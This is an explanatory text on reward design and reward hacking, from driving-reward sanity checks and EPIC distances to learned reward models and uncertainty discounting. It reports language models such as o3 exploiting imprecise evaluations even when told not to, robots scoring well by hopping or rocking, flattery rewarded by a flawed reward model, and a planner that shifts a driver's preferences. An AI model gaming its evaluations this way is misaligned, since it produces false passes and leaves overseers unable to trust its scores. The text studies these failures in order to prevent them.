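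Newer language models have not always exploited imprecise evaluation functions more than older ones. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a forum post, compares five models from 2024 and 2025 in four scenarios. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scenarios by far the most, often even when told not to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so less than the company's earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The exact order deserves little weight, because the results were sensitive to small changes and the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was one of the five models. Developers also train their models differently, so a comparison between two models cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of training.

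Cheating rates also combine how often a model tries to cheat with how often it succeeds. Suppose a weak model tries to cheat on 60 per cent of impossible tasks and succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, while a strong model tries on 30 per cent and succeeds in four fifths. The strong model tries half as often but passes 24 per cent of the tasks, compared with 12 per cent for the weak one. A rising rate may therefore reflect growing skill rather than a growing tendency to cheat. The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to change the training or secure the tests, but hardly matters to someone who relies on the score, since the strong model produces twice as many false passes either way.

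The evaluator's capability matters as well as the agent's. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger proxy model reduced over-optimisation, while a larger language model left it about the same. If developers improve both the agent and the evaluator, the outcome depends on which improves faster, and a fixed set of software tests does not improve at all. The evidence suggests that greater capability makes the problem worse when it lets the agent use an exploit that scores higher than doing the task as intended. The abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found suggest that tests on weaker agents may give no warning of when this will happen.

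## Checking and revising an evaluation function

A designer can find some faults in an evaluation function before training by working out how it scores behaviour that people already agree about. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight such sanity checks and applies them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars, 10 of which it examines in detail.

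Four of the checks identify definite faults. A reward fails them if it encourages a way of driving instead of an outcome, scores a worse drive above a better one, tolerates too much risk, or contains a loophole that an agent can learn to exploit. Failing any of the other four is only a warning sign. This happens if the reward leaves out an outcome or counts one twice, if its designer tuned it by trial and error, or if the publication does not fully describe the problem.

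At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Only one of the 10 publications fully stated its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

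### The break-even crash rate

Knox and colleagues compared two cases, a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both scores for nine of the rewards, and seven of those scored the crash higher than staying parked.

It is easy to accidentally write a reward that scores a crash higher than staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 12 km trip and loses 5 for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 6 − 5 = 1, while staying parked scores 0. Raising the crash penalty to 100 corrects the order, because crashing halfway then scores 6 − 100 = −94.

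A reward with the right order may still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, let p be the chance of completing the trip and 1 − p the chance of crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked score the same when

12p − 94(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 94/106, or about 0.89. An agent that maximises this reward would therefore rather drive than stay parked even if it crashed on one trip in ten. At the break-even point, the car completes 94/12 trips for each crash. That is 94 km, plus the 6 km before the crash, so it crashes once every 100 km. A shorter calculation confirms this, since each kilometre earns 1 and each crash costs 100.

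Suppose, in round numbers, that experienced drivers have one reported crash every 500,000 km and drivers aged 16 and 17 have one every 100,000 km. The penalty would have to be 500,000 to require the safety of an experienced driver. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, which here gives one crash every 2,700 km. With a penalty of 100, a car that crashes 27 times as often as the drunk teenage driver is still acceptable.

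Even the strictest of the nine published rewards scored driving above not driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real crash rates are the wrong standard, but that exception does not apply to the other eight.

A large penalty may prevent learning. A beginner that crashes every 50 km loses 1 per kilometre with a penalty of 100 and about 10,000 per kilometre with a penalty of 500,000, so it may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer still has to write down the true penalty in both cases.

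These checks require only pencil and paper, but they test only the cases somebody thinks of. A reward with a penalty of 500,000 could still encourage a car to follow too closely. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It also noted that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages any undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving.

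### Trial and error

Most designers find such behaviour by training an agent, watching it and changing the reward. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 of 24 surveyed practitioners did too.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people choose rewards for an agent. The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train the agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The goal was to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings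 and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Sixteen of the 30, or 53 per cent, submitted a reward whose best policy did not achieve the purpose in every layout. One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The agent receives a reward at every step, so the ranking can produce bad behaviour even though it looks sensible. By a rough calculation, staying at the water and drinking averages between 0.44 and 0.5 per step. Going back and forth between water and food averages about 0.65 if they are three steps apart, but only about 0.4 if they are nine steps apart, because the agent often becomes thirsty on the way. At nine steps, the policy with the most reward is therefore to stay at the water and never eat. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants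 had ranked states in this way, by how good each one was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up.

Participants also overfitted their rewards to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues could assess this for 22 people, who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. They retrained agents on all of each person's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. This criterion is broad, because a submitted reward could do well with two of the algorithms and still count as overfitted.

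The computer experiments give stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents achieved the purpose. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a rank correlation of 0.07, so a random pair of rewards kept its order about 54 per cent of the time, hardly more than by chance. A designer who tunes a reward with one setting learns little about how it will work with another. Tuning a reward with one algorithm also makes comparisons with other algorithms unfair, since the reward favours the one used for tuning.

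Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for two uses. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, or may correct the true reward after watching an agent and realising that it measures the wrong outcome. They do not accept tuning the true reward until an agent learns quickly, because this changes the problem to suit the solution.

The choice of test environments also affects which flaws a designer finds. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that selects environments likely to expose a flaw in the reward, so that the designer can revise it before deployment. In one useful environment, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. A simple measure of difficulty would have rated some of the most useful environments as easy. The experiments simulated the designer from a known true reward, so they do not show how well people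 would use the program's suggestions.

### Language models as reward designers

By 2026, language models could carry out the whole cycle of writing a reward as a short program, training agents on it, reading the results and revising the program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods of this kind on simulated robots. Most of them trained 40 agents per search, in five rounds of eight. The researchers also tried 30 changes to the procedure, such as giving the model a summary of the results, and only four clearly helped. Combining a few simple choices produced two new methods that ranked first and second.

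Better scores did not reliably mean better behaviour. On tasks that required a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. They then scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

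The rating exercise was small and its raters had helped write the paper, but anyone can reproduce the hopping robot's score. The benchmark's own reward was faulty in these cases, so a more effective search only found better ways to exploit it. Replacing the benchmark score with another model's judgement of the recordings may not help. In some recordings the camera angle hid whether the robot had succeeded, and the model scored them anyway until people noticed and changed the angle.

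### Comparing rewards without training

Training 40 agents to compare a few reward functions takes a lot of computation. A designer can instead calculate how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers without changing the best policy.

EPIC, a distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes both kinds of difference. Let R be the reward for a step from state s to state s′, and let M(s) be the average reward for a step that starts in s and ends in a state drawn at random. Let m be the average of M over all states. EPIC replaces each reward with

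R + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm.

Suppose somebody has added a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, and the average potential is φ. This changes M(s) by γφ − Φ(s) and m by γφ − φ. The replacement therefore changes by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[γφ − Φ(s′)] − [γφ − Φ(s)] − γ[γφ − φ],

and every term cancels. The shaping has disappeared, although nobody had to know what it was.

EPIC then takes a sample of steps and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

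√((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling a reward does not change its distance from another reward. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC distance is fast to calculate, but a small distance does not guarantee a good result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports the distances between rewards written by language models and the benchmark's own. For three of four methods, the distance on a set of robot-arm tasks was about 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. But distance was almost unrelated to the agents' scores, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on another set. Revision also rarely brought the rewards closer to the benchmark's. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of task and method and rose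 in 10.

This has at least two explanations. First, the benchmark scores agents after limited training, and rewards with the same best policy can differ greatly in how easily an agent learns from them. Second, the researchers measured the distance on steps taken by a competent agent, so it provides little information about the unusual states that a reward-hacking agent would visit.

EPIC also treats some equivalent rewards as different. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal chance. Rewards of 0 and 2 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so the best policy is the same. The STARC distances, which Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, treat such rewards as equivalent. A small STARC distance also guarantees a limit on how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising one function instead of the other. To use these distances, however,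 the designer has to know how likely each outcome is.

All these distances require a second reward function for comparison, and a designer who had the true one would use it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) therefore compares a reward function's ranking of behaviour with a person's. If a driver ranks five trips, for example, the designer can check ten pairs and examine those on which the driver and the reward function disagree. The paper warns that the result may mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from what they believe.

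### What behaviour reveals about its purpose

A designer who has a good example of the behaviour but no formula for it can try to infer an evaluation function from the example, which control engineers call inverse optimal control. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman posed the basic problem of whether a given controller minimises any quadratic cost, meaning a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort added up over time.

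If the idealised car's controller corrects continuously and the cost is the squared error plus w times the squared correction, the best gain is 1/√w, as it was for the car with the slower engine. Every positive gain is therefore optimal for some weight w, so calling such a controller optimal is uninformative unless the cost is stated.

Kalman's general condition does exclude some controllers. For a linear system with one control input, a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost only if its feedback never amplifies an oscillating disturbance to that input, whatever the frequency. Consider the car whose engine takes about a second to build up force, and suppose the controller responds to the acceleration e′ as well as the speed error e. With a throttle command of −Ke − ce′, the error follows

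e″ + (1 + c)e′ + Ke = 0,

and Kalman's condition becomes

(1 + c)² ≥ 1 + 2K.

If the controller ignores acceleration, c is 0 and the condition fails for every positive gain. With a gain of 4, c must be at least 2. When c is exactly 2, the controller minimises the total of 16e² plus the squared command.

Even unlimited observation of the car could not distinguish that cost from some others. Multiplying it by 10 does not change which controller is best. Neither does adding any multiple of e × e′, because the integral of e × e′ from the start until the car settles is minus half the squared starting error, which no controller can change. Adding this term is another case of potential-based shaping.

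In reinforcement learning the ambiguity is greater, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Methods that infer rewards from demonstrations therefore need extra assumptions, usually about the form of the reward and how well the demonstrator performs. The second assumption is hard to verify, because a driver who slows down on hills may want to save fuel or may not have noticed the speedometer, and the recorded speeds are the same in both cases.

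### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues apply the same backward reasoning to the reward function. A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there, so in their approach the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in light of those situations.

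Suppose the designer of a trip planner tests it only on dry roads and writes a reward of 1 for each minute saved. The penalty the designer would actually want for crossing ice might be 0 or 10, and the planner initially considers them equally likely. Because no test involved ice, the designer would have written the same reward in either case, so the reward provides no evidence about ice and the two penalties remain equally likely. A shortcut across ice that saves 3 minutes scores +3 under the reward as written, but −2 on average over the two possibilities and −7 in the worse case, so the planner takes the dry road. If the tests had included ice and the designer had still written no penalty, the planner could have inferred that ice was probably acceptable.

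Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximate versions of this inference to make their agents plan cautiously in new environments, and found that this could reduce harmful side effects. Booth and colleagues' results support the premise, since many experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. But the planner can be cautious about ice only if ice is among the features it considers. It may also avoid a harmless new road surface for the same reason that it avoids ice.

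### Learning the reward from comparisons

Developers of language models more often fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. The model assigns each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 75 per cent of people prefer A to B, A's score should be higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score has no effect.

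One check is to measure the reward model's error on comparisons held out from training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a learned reward can have a low error on the data and still produce a policy that loses a great deal of true reward. This happens mainly because optimisation changes which situations occur. If the expected error is low enough, however, an agent trained on the learned reward cannot do much worse than the best possible policy.

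Suppose one answer in 10,000 in the data flatters the user, and the reward model scores such answers 10 points too high but makes no other mistakes. Its average error on this data is 0.001. An agent trained on this reward may flatter every user, which would raise the average error on its answers to 10.

The same example shows why a low enough average error does give a guarantee. If every kind of answer makes up at least one ten-thousandth of the data, the error on any kind is at most 10,000 times the average. To guarantee an error below 0.1 on every kind, the average must be below 0.00001, a hundred times lower than in the example. No average is low enough to give a guarantee for a kind of answer that never occurs in the data.

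### Discounting doubtful rewards

Another approach is to have the agent act on its doubts about the reward while it learns. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimators and measures how much they disagree about an action. A second measure is how much human annotators disagree about its reward. With the settings Singha used in the tests, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

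μ / (1 + σ₁ + σ₂),

where μ is the average estimated value, σ₁ is the spread among the estimators and σ₂ is the spread among the annotators. An action with an estimated value of 8 and a total spread of 1.5 scores 3.2. A safer one with a value of 5 and a spread of 0.2 scores about 4.2, so the agent prefers it.

The formula goes wrong when values are negative. Suppose one action has an estimated loss of 5 with no spread, and another has an estimated loss of 10 with a spread of 4. Their scores are −5 and −2, so the agent chooses the larger and less certain loss. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers an action's score assumes that μ is positive. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from μ would avoid this problem.

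The main tests used grids with trap squares, which give the agent a reward but count as harmful under the true objective. On the largest grid, Singha reports 274 visits to traps during the last 100 rounds of training, 93.6 per cent fewer than the roughly 4,290 for a standard method. There are several reasons to treat these results with caution.

- The annotators were simulated, and Singha gave one of them five times as much random error at the traps as elsewhere. The annotators' disagreement therefore marked the very squares the agent was supposed to avoid.
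- The published numbers are inconsistent. Another table gives 10 visits instead of 274 for a grid of the same size. On the smallest grid, the observed return of 9.1 and the true return of −4.0 differ by 13.1, but the paper gives the gap as 3.2.
- Avoiding traps is not the same as doing the task. A true return of −4.0 is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps, at −0.1 a step, without reaching the goal.

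Disagreement can reveal confusion about what is good, but real annotators may also agree and be wrong. If all of them like a flattering answer, σ₂ is zero, and the formula leaves the undeserved reward in place unless the estimators happen to disagree.

### Guarantees for a function that changes

Selfridge and Feurzeig wanted an agent that would not only treat its instructions as possibly wrong but also follow its user's wishes as they change. Such an agent has to revise its evaluation function as it works, but most of the guarantees available to a designer assume that the function stays fixed.

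Some guarantees still hold after the evaluation function changes. In the cruise control with a gain of 0.5, the error shrinks to 0.95 of its previous value at each reading, whatever the setpoint, so the proof of stability still holds if the driver changes the setpoint from 20 to 22 m/s. If the setpoint keeps moving, the car lags behind it. For example, a setpoint that rises by 0.1 m/s each second requires an acceleration of 0.1 m/s², which the controller supplies only when the car is 0.2 m/s too slow. The error is then guaranteed to stay near 0.2 m/s rather than disappear, which is still a precise guarantee.

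Learning agents can have similar guarantees, with larger lags. Singha proves that learning converges if the discount applied to each reward is fixed, but in training the discount changes as the estimators learn. Suppose the discounted rewards change by at most δ between one full update of the value estimates and the next. With the grid tests' discount factor of 0.95, the correct values then move by at most 20δ per update, while each update reduces the remaining error to 95 per cent of its size. The error therefore settles at no more than

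0.95 × 20δ / 0.05 = 380δ.

If the changes in reward shrink to zero, so does the error. If they continue at 0.01 per update, the estimates may be wrong by up to 3.8, nearly as much as the reward of 4 for entering a trap.

Designers can limit the problem by revising the function in separate versions. The function is fixed within each version, so the usual analysis applies, and designers can repeat the sanity checks before the next version takes effect. However, scores from different versions are not comparable, so a hill-climber must rescore its current setting after each revision.

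Neither bound covers an agent that can influence the revision. Suppose a driver now rates the motorway 10 and a scenic road 4, but would rate the scenic road 12 after a month of using it. A planner that maximises the driver's future ratings will choose the scenic road every day, although the driver now dislikes it. The driver may be grateful later, or may have got used to arriving late. The goal "what the user will come to want" does not determine which of these counts as success, because it does not specify which changes of mind the planner may cause. The designer could let the planner learn only from changes it did not cause, but would then need a way to identify them.
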